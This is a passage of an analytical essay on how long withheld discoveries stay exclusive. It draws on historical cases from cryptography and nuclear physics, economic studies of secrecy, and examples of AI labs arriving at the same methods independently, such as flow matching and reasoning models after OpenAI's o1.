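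A loose standard for what counts as the same discovery is partly right for a developer that wants to keep an advantage, because a rival could do just as well with a different method that does the same job. But a vague early version of an idea wouldn't be enough for the rival, and the historical lists of independent discoveries include many of those.

Independence is hard to establish as well. Of the 36 cases before 1700 in Merton's study, 92% led to bitter disputes over who was first, and the figure was still 33% for the first half of the twentieth century. Some scientists accused their rivals of stealing. Others may have borrowed unknowingly, since people can forget reading an idea and later take it for their own. Merton describes how the statistician W. Allen Wallis introduced a way of numbering tables, then learned that a 1932 handbook had used it. Wallis was almost certain that the handbook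 was in his office. A researcher who moves between AI labs could easily make the same mistake.

### Open publication

Most of the listed cases come from fields where scientists published their results. Publication gives everyone the same starting point, so several people are more likely to take the next step at about the same time. But it also reduces the number of multiples, because it stops people from finishing work that somebody else has already published.

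If a developer withholds one idea, its rivals still have almost all the same knowledge to build on, and they don't learn that they can stop looking. Independent discovery could then be more common than the historical record suggests. If every lab withheld most of its ideas for years, the labs would have less knowledge in common, and independent discovery could become rarer. Cases in which scientists kept a result to themselves are more informative. Henry Cavendish, for example, left findings unpublished that others later made again.

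Published work that nobody notices is much like a withheld result. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in the 1860s to little effect, and Ogburn and Thomas list three botanists who arrived at similar results in 1900. If the rate of discovery had been constant, it would be very unlikely for about 35 years to pass with no rediscovery and then for three to occur in one year. A better explanation is that the problem had become much easier by 1900, or that many more people had started to work on it.

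## Has secrecy held back other discoverers in the past?

Mendel's results went unnoticed, but governments and companies have hidden other discoveries on purpose. In four cases from cryptography and nuclear physics where the secret later came out, outsiders made the same discovery about one to 16 years after the hidden one. Historians can't count secrets that nobody has revealed or rediscovered, so the known cases probably make rediscovery look more certain than it is.

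### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering keys safely was a major problem for armed forces. In 1969 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, thought of a way to avoid this. The receiver would announce a procedure that anyone could use to scramble a message but only someone with an extra piece of information could reverse. Ellis couldn't find a mathematical function that behaved this way, according to *Non-secret encryption*.

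His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in November 1973. In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), the receiver multiplies two prime numbers and sends out only the product, N. The sender raises each number in the message to the power N, divides the result by N and sends the remainder. Anyone who knows the two primes can easily undo this. An eavesdropper would have to factor N, which takes far too long if the primes are large.

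In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, devised a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that it closely resembled the method the American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published two years later.

Diffie, Hellman and Ralph Merkle had Ellis's general idea by 1976, about seven years after he did. In 1977, four years after Cocks by The Aperiodical's count, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman announced the RSA method, which is essentially Cocks's scheme. This is an unusually clear case of independent discovery, because GCHQ disclosed its work only in 1997 and Diffie and Hellman had known nothing about it, according to the US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

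Secrecy may have slowed GCHQ as well. Its staff took about four years to turn Ellis's idea into a practical scheme, while outside researchers took about one year to get from Diffie and Hellman's paper to RSA. Cocks, who found GCHQ's scheme, was a young recruit and his solution was very simple, so GCHQ was probably slow because few mathematicians had heard of the problem.

### Differential cryptanalysis

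Differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers, stayed secret much longer. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. The United States adopted the resulting cipher as a national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), in 1977. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds. In each round it combines part of the message with part of the secret key and looks up the result in eight tables.

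To attack such a cipher, a codebreaker encrypts two messages that differ in a known way. The cipher combines both with the same key, so the key cancels out when the codebreaker compares them. Some input differences to a table produce a particular output difference unusually often. For one input difference in the first DES table, eight of the 32 possible pairs give the same output difference. If the pairs were spread evenly over the 16 possible output differences, only two would. The codebreaker can work out parts of the key by tracking the most likely differences through all the rounds for a huge number of message pairs.

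Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers at IBM, revealed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew this method by 1974 and designed the tables to resist it. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American counterpart of GCHQ, IBM published the cipher but not the reasoning behind its design. Publishing that reasoning would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and so weakened the American lead in cryptography.

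Outsiders first came close to finding the method in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas to break FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began to investigate the method in Israel that year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990 in an attack on a newer version of FEAL. Biham and Shamir (1990), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, showed that the method could break an eight-round DES in a few minutes on a personal computer.

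Outsiders therefore took 14 years to start on the method and 16 to publish it. IBM's team kept quiet about it for 18 years, as Biham and Shamir note in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*. The knowledge served its purpose in the meantime, because an attack on the full DES would have needed about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the target's machine.

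As with Mendel's laws, years passed before anyone else found the idea, and then several people found it at almost the same time. Academic cryptography barely existed in 1974. By 1988 the field had grown, and new ciphers such as FEAL gave researchers easier targets than DES. The researchers may also have learned from one another, so their results don't count as three fully separate discoveries.

IBM's silence led many people to suspect that the company was hiding a deliberate weakness in DES, when the secret was actually a strength. Outsiders still recovered several of the design rules by studying the published tables.

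### Nuclear fission, 1939–1942

The physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear secrecy before anyone had made a discovery that needed to be kept secret. From 1933 he looked for a chain reaction, in which a particle striking one nucleus releases two more particles, which strike two more nuclei, and so on. In January 1939 he learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms, a process called fission. A chain reaction would then be possible if each fission released enough new neutrons. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct Szilard's campaign to keep Nazi Germany from learning whether it did.

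Szilard first asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on fission. He warned that secrecy might become necessary and promised to send a cable if American physicists agreed on it. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later about his own fission research and didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

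Szilard and Fermi had just found the same thing at Columbia. Theirs was the only other laboratory doing a similar experiment, though the French believed that laboratories everywhere were racing them. Even with only two groups working on it, an independent discovery came within weeks.

Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, and Szilard tried to keep it secret. He and his allies persuaded the Columbia group to delay its papers and a group in Washington to withhold future ones. Leading British physicists offered support. Under the plan, physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would wait to print them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. The physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled the proposal to Paris on 31 March.

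Joliot's group refused because Joliot disliked secrecy on principle and the plan seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. The group also needed to publish first to attract money for nuclear power. Its members doubted that the papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union, and a mistaken news report had convinced them that Americans had already announced the main result.

On 22 April, *Nature* published the French group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries started official research. One group's refusal was enough to defeat the plan to keep such results secret, as the unilateralist's curse would predict, although the French acted partly out of self-interest rather than a mistaken view of the common good.

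Voluntary secrecy worked better a year later. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when war broke out, but American journals still accepted papers on it. Szilard held back his own paper on how to build a reactor, and in May 1940 he persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting the element later named plutonium. In June, two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium without noticing its connection to fission.

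The protests over that paper helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuade journal editors to send him papers on fission. A committee circulated the sensitive ones to a small number of researchers, and Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government involvement.

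The lack of published fission papers was also a clue that secret work was under way. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched the journals and found that nobody in America, Britain or Germany had published on fission for two years. According to the Linda Hall Library, he wrote to Stalin that those countries must be building a bomb. Stalin ordered a research project that September, but the letter may not have been decisive. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Nuclear Museum, 2018), Holloway, a Stanford historian of the Soviet bomb, describes other intelligence that had reached Moscow, including a British report that a spy had passed on in October 1941, which concluded that a bomb was feasible.

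### Did the silence mislead Germany?

The withheld result that might have mattered most was about graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor like the one Szilard had in mind needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs extremely few. Fermi thought it absurd to keep the figure secret, but he did so when a senior colleague asked him to.

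Later that year German physicists made their own measurement and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, but never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

That claim is disputable. A published figure would have given the Germans good reason to repeat their measurement, but graphite alone wouldn't have given them a bomb programme. Holloway cites an estimate that only about 1,000 people worked on the German project, and he describes German physicists as divided. When the armaments minister asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum. Soviet scientists didn't seriously consider carbon at first either, and the British thought it an unlikely choice, so the secrecy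 may have held back an ally as much as it did Germany.

Secrecy didn't stop physicists from finding other fission results independently. Between June 1939 and February 1940, physicists in America, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a reactor would run with a suitable moderator, and none of them published this. In spring 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Birmingham that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium rather than tons. The Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton estimated 10 kilograms in a paper that was still unpublished when Germany invaded in June 1941.

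The Soviet calculation came about a year after the British one and before the spy's report arrived, so it was probably independent. Both used a method that Peierls had already published, after wondering whether to publish it.

The builders of the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, copied an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to them, so the bomb is not a case of independent discovery. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have succeeded without espionage, but more slowly. Uranium was a severe constraint. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough, and by 1951 the programme involved more than 600,000 people, many of them miners.

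Former Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept", according to *A tale of openness and secrecy* in Physics Today. They were right about much of the basic physics, but the design information that Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union was secret and saved its bomb programme time.

### The staged hydrogen bomb

A staged hydrogen bomb uses radiation from a fission explosion to compress and ignite a separate fusion fuel. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out this design in the United States in 1951. The physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952 that Teller was probably the only scientist in the country who could have discovered it.

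Andrei Sakharov's group in the Soviet Union had the same idea by spring 1954, about three years later. The evidence for that date is thin. No documents cover the crucial period, and historians have only three fragments of oral history, according to a *Scientific American* article quoted in *Sakharov's third idea* (2012). In one, a close associate recalls that Sakharov gathered the theorists and explained how the walls of a casing could reflect radiation.

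Whether the Soviet group arrived at its design unaided is still in dispute. The American Nuclear Society's *The spark of the Super* credits both the Soviet Union and Britain with independent progress. Goncharov (1996), in *Thermonuclear Milestones*, writes more cautiously that espionage aided early Soviet work on fusion weapons, but that Soviet scientists developed many important ideas themselves. The United States had also tested a staged device in November 1952, so the Soviet group could have known that some design worked, even without details.

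If spying or the test helped, unaided discovery would have taken longer than three years. People without a weapons programme learned the mechanism much later, when *The Progressive* published it in the late 1970s.

### What happens when knowledge stops flowing

The four cases show when the first outsiders reached the same discovery, but they can't show how much secrecy slowed other research. Economists have measured that in three larger studies.

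During the Second World War, the US patent office could order inventors to keep their applications secret. Gross studied more than 11,000 of these orders in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*. They were most common in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials, and the office lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. An invention from 1940 could therefore have been secret for five years, and one from 1945 for only a few months.

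Secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), an American think tank's summary of Gross's work. The 1940 patents may have been cited less because they were kept secret longer. But the 1945 inventions were also newer when the war ended and perhaps more useful to peacetime industry, so the 15% difference doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy.

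More broadly, Gross finds that the orders reduced and delayed follow-on invention. Firms that received them also moved their patenting out of the affected fields until at least 1960. The orders do seem to have kept the technology out of public view, but we can't tell from patent citations whether foreign engineers found the same things on their own.

In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied a much wider break in scientific communication. The First World War cut off scientists in Germany and its allies from those on the other side, and a boycott kept them apart for years afterwards. Citations to recent foreign research fell, and the titles of papers from the two sides became less similar.

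The economists compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. Both groups lived through the war, so the comparison removes much of the effect of conscription and shortages. After 1914, those who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in top journals and produced less research that earned Nobel nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

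Productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%. If this holds for AI, withholding a few breakthroughs could slow the field more than withholding many minor results.

Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, examined a change in the opposite direction. The United States used to publish patent applications only when it granted the patent. A new law covering applications filed after 28 November 2000 made it publish most of them 18 months after filing, about a year and a half earlier than before. Many of the same inventions also had European patents, which the law didn't affect, so the economists used these "twins" to estimate what would have happened without the change.

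American patents received more follow-on citations, and sooner, under a law that led to earlier publication. Companies in fields with long waits for a patent grant had the most to gain from the law. In an earlier version of their paper, Hegde and colleagues reported that companies whose wait was one standard deviation longer raised their research spending by 4%.

Earlier publication also reduced the overlap between very similar patents, while more distant patents in related areas became more similar. This is probably because inventors who could see a rival's work built on it instead of repeating it.

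### Slower, but still moving

The studies and the historical cases are compatible, because losing access to knowledge can slow every rival without stopping any of them. In the earlier example, five rivals each needed 30 months on average to find a withheld idea. If losing access to related work made each rival 20% less likely to find the idea in any given month, the average time to the first rediscovery would rise from six months to 7.5, and each rival's average time would rise from 30 months to 37.5.

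A rival can also compensate for secrecy by spending more. The Soviet bomb project was still a modest laboratory effort in early 1945. After Hiroshima, Stalin made it the country's first priority and told its scientific leader to spare no expense. The patent studies mostly cover ordinary inventions that no government was trying to develop regardless of cost, so they are better evidence about the usual pace of research than about a determined competitor.

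The break in scientific exchange after 1914 cut scientists off from nearly everything new that the other side produced. It is therefore a better guide to what would happen if all the leading AI labs hid most of their work than to what would happen if one lab hid one method.

### Why some secrets lasted longer

Of the four secrets, only differential cryptanalysis took outside researchers more than a decade to find. The table compares the conditions in each case.

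| Secret | Time until outsiders found it | Outside researchers | What outsiders could see | Outside demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | 14–16 years | Very few at first | A published cipher, without its design reasons | Weak at first |
| Public-key cryptography | 4 years for RSA, about 7 for the general idea | Few, but growing in number | Nothing | Growing, from business |
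| Staged hydrogen bomb | About 3 years, perhaps with help | A large state programme | A test explosion in 1952 | Very strong |
| Small critical mass for a uranium bomb | About 1 year | Strong groups in several countries | Published physics, including the method | Strong once war had begun |

These conditions tend to occur together, and four cases are too few to separate their effects, but the pattern makes sense. In 1974 hardly anyone outside government and IBM studied modern ciphers, few businesses needed them, and the design of DES revealed little about the attack it was built to resist. Once companies and universities took an interest in cryptography, the number of people who might find the attack grew quickly.

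AI today mostly lacks these protections. Many thousands of people do AI research at companies and universities. Demand is intense, since a better method can bring in revenue almost at once. Companies also sell their models to the public, so rivals can see roughly what a new method achieves. In all three respects, AI is closer to the nuclear cases than to cryptography in 1974.

Some AI methods could still stay secret for a long time. DES shows that a company can sell a product for years without revealing an important idea behind it. A lab could also use a method only on internal systems, which would give rivals nothing to examine. Fewer groups could discover methods that need enormous experiments, much as only a state could build a hydrogen bomb. But IBM's secret lasted partly because few outsiders were looking for it, whereas every AI developer is looking for ways to make its models cheaper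 and more capable.

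## Do AI labs arrive at the same methods independently?

If every AI developer is looking for cheaper and more capable models, some of them should find the same methods. Published AI research contains several clear cases of independent discovery. These are easier to check than most older cases because AI researchers usually post a dated public draft (a preprint) before a conference or journal accepts the paper.

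### How to test for independence

Submission dates are the easiest evidence to get. When two groups post the same method a few days apart, the second can't have built its project on the first group's paper, because the proofs and experiments take months. A gap of several weeks is less conclusive, since a group could rework a half-finished project after reading a rival's draft.

Dates can't show whether two groups had private contact. The groups may share an employer or a former student, or their members may have attended the same workshop. Papers rarely mention such links, so an outsider can sometimes show that contact was likely but can almost never rule it out.

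The groups may also have built on the same earlier papers. That would make the coincidence less surprising, but withholding would be no more effective, because rivals would still have those papers.

Finally, researchers may say how they came to the idea. A later group's claim that it worked independently is weak evidence, because few researchers would admit to borrowing. The claim is stronger evidence when the earlier group makes it about the later one, because the earlier group is giving up a claim to sole credit.

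### Three pairs

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses data such as images into short random codes and learns to rebuild the data from them. New codes then produce new images. Training is difficult because corrections have to pass back through a random choice. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam solved this in December 2013 by drawing the random noise separately, then having the network shift and scale it. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra of DeepMind posted the same solution less than four weeks later. Kingma and Welling later wrote that the DeepMind group had worked independently.

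That solution doesn't work when the random choice is between separate options, such as one word or another. In November 2016 two groups proposed replacing the sharp choice with a blend of the options that becomes sharper as training goes on. Eric Jang, Shixiang Gu and Ben Poole called their version Gumbel-softmax, and Chris Maddison, Andriy Mnih and Yee Whye Teh called theirs the Concrete distribution. The preprints appeared a day apart, largely because both groups were submitting to the same conference and had the same deadline. Contact between the groups is also harder to rule out here because both included researchers from Google's AI laboratories, though Jang's group described the other discovery as independent.

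The third pair comes from commercial rivals. In a transformer, each word draws on all the earlier words, which takes a great deal of computation in long texts. In February 2025 the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI posted papers two days apart on a way to reduce this computation. Both methods divide the earlier text into blocks, score each block for relevance and use only the best ones. DeepSeek's version also uses the most recent words and a compressed summary of the whole text. Moonshot reported that its method was already handling long requests to its Kimi chatbot, so the company must have had it before DeepSeek published. Both companies could draw on many published papers on skipping parts of a text, and their staff may well have known one another.

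### Flow matching

In autumn 2022, three groups published essentially the same method for training image generators. Liu, Gong and Liu (2022) posted *Flow Straight and Fast*, which calls its version rectified flow, on 7 September. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden (2022) posted *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants* at the end of the month, and Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022) posted *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* in early October. The method has since become important well beyond images. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) cites all three papers as its origin and lists later uses in video, speech, proteins and robotics.

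All three groups wanted a model that gradually turns random noise into an image. An image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. A neural network gives a velocity, v(x, t), for every point x and every time t from 0 to 1. To make an image, a program starts at a random point at time 0 and follows these velocities until time 1.

Researchers had previously trained such networks by simulating the whole journey again and again, which was too slow for large images. The new method needs no simulation during training:

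1. Pick a random noise point, x₀, and a real image, x₁.
2. Pick a random time t and find the point x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, which lies on the straight line between them.
3. Adjust the network to reduce the squared error |v(x_t, t) − (x₁ − x₀)|², where x₁ − x₀ is the velocity along the line.

Many of these lines cross at any given point, and the network's input doesn't identify which line the point is on, so the network minimizes its squared error by predicting the average velocity. If half the lines through a point have a velocity of 3 and the other half have −1, the network learns a velocity of 1. Each group proved that following these averages turns the noise into the right distribution of images, because averaging doesn't change the flow into or out of any region.

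The steps above use the formula from Liu and colleagues. Lipman and colleagues let each line end in a tiny cloud of width σ around the image instead of exactly on it, which makes the target velocity x₁ − (1 − σ)x₀. When σ is zero, this becomes x₁ − x₀, the same formula that Liu and colleagues use.

Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden allow any smooth curve I_t from x₀ to x₁. They train a network v to minimise the average of |v|² − 2v·I_t′, where I_t′ is the velocity along the curve. The network can't affect |I_t′|², so adding it leaves the best v unchanged and gives |v − I_t′|². On a straight line, I_t′ is x₁ − x₀, so this becomes |v − (x₁ − x₀)|², the same formula as before.

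The groups added different things to it. Liu and colleagues added a step called reflow, which trains a second network on the start and end points that the first one produces. This straightens the paths, so the program can follow them in fewer steps. They tested it on small pictures, using a score that is lower for more realistic pictures. When the program made each picture in a single step, the first network scored 378 and the second scored 12.21. Further training to imitate the second network's results lowered the score to 4.85.

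Lipman and colleagues showed that diffusion, then the leading method for image generation, is a special case of their framework. With straight paths, their model needed about 60% as many network evaluations as diffusion models to reach the same numerical accuracy. Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden focused on theory. Their method can connect any two distributions, not just noise and images, and they proved a limit on how far the generated distribution could be from the real one. They also showed how to search for the most efficient curve.

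The three papers appeared as preprints within about a month of each other, and all were submitted to the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), whose deadline was in late September. If the other two groups had started from the first preprint, they would have had about three weeks to develop the proofs, train the models and write the papers. That is very little time for a whole project, though enough to sharpen an argument.

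All three papers build on a 2018 method for describing a flow with a neural network and on work from 2020 that showed how to rewrite a diffusion model as such a flow. Two of them also discuss *Matching Normalizing Flows and Probability Paths on Manifolds* (Ben-Hamu, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), which tried to avoid simulation but had a biased training signal. Several of its authors went on to write the flow matching paper. Vanden-Eijnden had worked on maps between distributions since at least 2010, and Liu's group had just written about a related way to extend diffusion models. The groups therefore came from different directions to an idea that earlier work had put within reach by 2022.

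I see no sign in the papers that the research groups were in contact. They worked at Meta and the Weizmann Institute in Israel, at New York University, and at the University of Texas at Austin, and the papers share no authors.

The groups' own statements also support independence. Liu and colleagues, who posted first, wrote that the other groups had proposed the idea "concurrently", and both other papers describe the work in similar terms. Liu and colleagues also list a fourth group that arrived at the basic idea.

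If Meta had kept its version secret, two university groups would still have published the central idea. The idea would have come out about three weeks later if Liu's group had not published it. Only one of the three papers contains reflow, however, so in this case the groups converged on the central idea but not on every useful refinement. A lab might therefore be able to keep a refinement to itself for longer.

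### A search of 36,113 papers

Four well-documented cases can't show how common such convergence is. Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, searched for it in 36,113 papers submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and found very little. Huang used the technique Kim and colleagues had applied to physics, which looks for papers that later researchers use in the same way, and then filtered the matches.

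| Requirement | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year and very similar use by later papers | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| At least three citations each from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Both papers in an identified topic | 162 |
| Both papers in the same topic | 4 |

The citation filter removed nearly all the pairs. When a paper has hardly any citations, the technique has little data and can match it to almost anything. One of the closest matches paired a paper on networks with a paper on least-squares regression.

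Huang concludes that simultaneous discovery is about ten times rarer in AI than in physics and suggests that preprints are one reason. A group that sees a rival's preprint can cite it and build on it instead of developing the same work in parallel. Huang also suggests that over nine years researchers have time to settle on one paper as the source of an idea, and that some papers look alike only because they address the same benchmark.

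The preprint explanation is plausible, and the earlier model of five rivals shows how strong the effect could be. In that model, the first rival took an average of six months to find a withheld idea. If the developer instead posts a preprint and everyone reads it within two weeks, the chance that a rival finds the idea independently in that time is only 1 − e^(−0.5/6), or about 8%. Published duplicates would be rare even though a secret would last only six months on average. A low count of duplicates in an open field is therefore weak evidence about how long a withheld method would stay exclusive.

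The count itself is also unreliable. Huang included only citations between ICLR papers and could match only 77% of the papers to a citation database. About a third of the papers didn't fit any topic, so the search couldn't detect same-topic pairs among them.

To confirm independence, Huang also rejected any pair in which one paper cites the other. This rules out some of the best-documented cases. The three flow matching papers, all at ICLR 2023, cite one another because their authors recognised the overlap. Gumbel-softmax and the Concrete distribution, both at ICLR 2017, would fail for the same reason.

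Among the 80 closest matches, only one same-topic pair passed the check. One paper is about the measurements a robot needs to fit objects together, and the other presents a benchmark for safe handling with robot hands. Judging by their titles, they don't report the same discovery. The study shows that obvious duplicates are not common in the ICLR record, but its count of four pairs can't be used to estimate how often AI researchers make the same discovery.

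### Methods that labs keep secret

Every case so far is known because both groups published. Suppose two labs find the same methods, and each publishes one in five of them, chosen independently. Both labs would then publish only 4% of their shared discoveries. Another 32% would look like the work of one lab, and the remaining 64% would go unpublished.

A lab has more reason to hide a method if it thinks its rivals won't find it soon. Published methods may therefore be easier to rediscover than secret ones, in which case the published record would overstate how often labs find the same methods independently. But many researchers abandon a project when someone else publishes first, and the record understates independent discovery by leaving out those near-duplicates. Nobody outside the labs can tell which effect is larger.

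After a rival publishes a method, a lab's staff can say they already had it, but outsiders can't check the claim, and it makes the lab look good. Employees who have worked at two labs could compare their methods, though confidentiality agreements usually stop them from saying much.

### AI-assisted research

AI systems now do some of the research, and rival groups often use the same systems. In 2026 two groups used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to solve the same problem in quantum cryptography and submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*.

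The problem concerned unclonable encryption, which relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. The aim is to encrypt a message so that a thief can't split it into two versions that both become readable once the key is revealed. Earlier methods achieved this but were either inefficient or depended on unproven assumptions. Both new papers claim an efficient method that needs no such assumptions. Neither has been peer reviewed, though two specialists told Scientific American that the results looked convincing.

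Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, let the model work in two-hour stretches and redirected it when necessary. Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at two University of California campuses, ran it in a system built to propose and criticise solutions. Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same open question at a talk earlier that month. The two groups learned of the overlap only on the day they submitted, when a student who knew both Ragavan and Ananth noticed it.

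The dates and the separate work suggest that the two groups were independent, but their ideas came largely from one model. In such cases, the test of independence also needs to check whether both groups relied on the same model. The groups also shared a precursor. The construction that the model first produced for Ananth's group was essentially one that Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and her colleagues had published earlier that year. The new contribution was the proof that it was secure.

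The common source hardly matters for withholding, because a rival that gets the idea from a public model still has it. Ananth had half expected the collision, since "everybody has access to it". But this is a single case that made the news because of the coincidence. The question was also precise and public, and researchers can check a proof without running large experiments. By contrast, a lab looking for a better training method has to choose its own question and pay for experiments to test the answers.

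Studies of language models' output give broader evidence. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave standard creativity tests to people and a range of models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most answers were versions of either "time is a river" or "time is a weaver."

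Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had one model generate 4,000 research ideas on a topic, and only about 200 were distinct. Labs that ask similar models for ideas are therefore likely to get overlapping lists. However, these studies used older models and fairly simple prompts, and labs that get the same suggestions may not pursue the same ones or get them to work.

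Relying on one model also makes rivals succeed or fail together. Suppose five rivals ask a public model the same question, and each has a 50% chance of getting the answer. If their results were independent, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. If success depends only on the model and not on who asks, all five succeed half the time and all five fail the other half. The developer with the secret is then more likely to remain the only one that has it, but if it loses its lead, it loses it to all five at once. Real cases probably fall somewhere in between, because Ragavan had to guide the model through several rounds.

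A frontier lab may also have a stronger model than anyone outside can use, and that model may find methods that public ones can't. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the encryption problem a couple of years earlier. With the newly released model, he went from first idea to finished paper in about two weeks. Anyone who had the model before its release could have had a head start on this problem and many others. Broadbent worries about a division between "haves and have-nots" in research.

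Ideas that need such a model would stay exclusive at least until rivals could use a similarly capable one, and then several rivals might find them within weeks. The head start would be much shorter if other labs had equally capable unreleased models. Each lab could then find the same methods in private, and outsiders could not tell.

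## How fast do rivals catch up once a secret method is shown to work?

It is easier to measure how fast rivals catch up with a secret method once its owner releases a product built on it, because outsiders can count from the release date. The best-documented recent case is OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model that the public could use. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 without explaining its training method. The first rival model appeared about nine weeks after the release, and two Chinese companies published training methods after a little more than four months.

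### From Q* to o1

News of the project got out long before the product was released. In November 2023 Reuters reported that people inside OpenAI saw a project called Q* as a breakthrough. Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) reported in July that the project was now called Strawberry and involved post-training, the stage in which a developer adapts a model that has already learned from a large body of text. One source compared it to the Self-Taught Reasoner, a method Stanford researchers had published in 2022. In that method, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems and then trains on the reasoning that led to right answers. The source also said that OpenAI kept Strawberry's workings secret even from much of its own staff.

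In August, *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business* (Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati) reported that researchers hoped to put the technology in a chatbot as soon as that autumn. *OpenAI Shows ‘Strawberry’ AI to the Feds* (Palazzolo) reported that OpenAI had already demonstrated it to American national security officials and was using it to develop another model, Orion.

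OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, on 12 September. Metz (2024), in *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning*, reported that it was the model known internally as Strawberry. In its announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use a chain of thought, the working that it writes before it answers. Two graphs showed accuracy rising steadily with more of this training and with more time to think about each problem. On the AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. The announcement also included several example chains of thought.

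It left out the training problems, the scoring rules, the learning algorithm and the size of the model. Users saw only a summary of each chain of thought. OpenAI's stated reasons for hiding the full text included its wish to monitor the model's unedited reasoning and "competitive advantage". Developers who used o1 in their own software had to pay for reasoning text they couldn't read, which Willison found frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

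Five rivals followed within six months.

| Developer | Model | Date | Time since o1-preview | What the developer made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | k0-math | 16 November 2024 | 9 weeks | Test results |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 10 weeks | A chatbot with visible reasoning |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 11 weeks | Weights |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 14 weeks | Access to the model |
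| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 19 weeks | Weights and a recipe |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1.5 | 20 January 2025 | 19 weeks | A recipe |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 weeks | Access to the model |

The November models were previews, and k0-math handled only mathematics, so nine weeks probably understates how long rivals took to catch up. The method they were chasing was very valuable, though. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI, estimated that GPT-4o's initial training would have needed roughly ten times as much compute to match o1 on mathematics and science tests, while the reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the cost. The tenfold estimate is very uncertain, and part of the gain comes from letting the model think for longer when it answers.

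### DeepSeek's recipe

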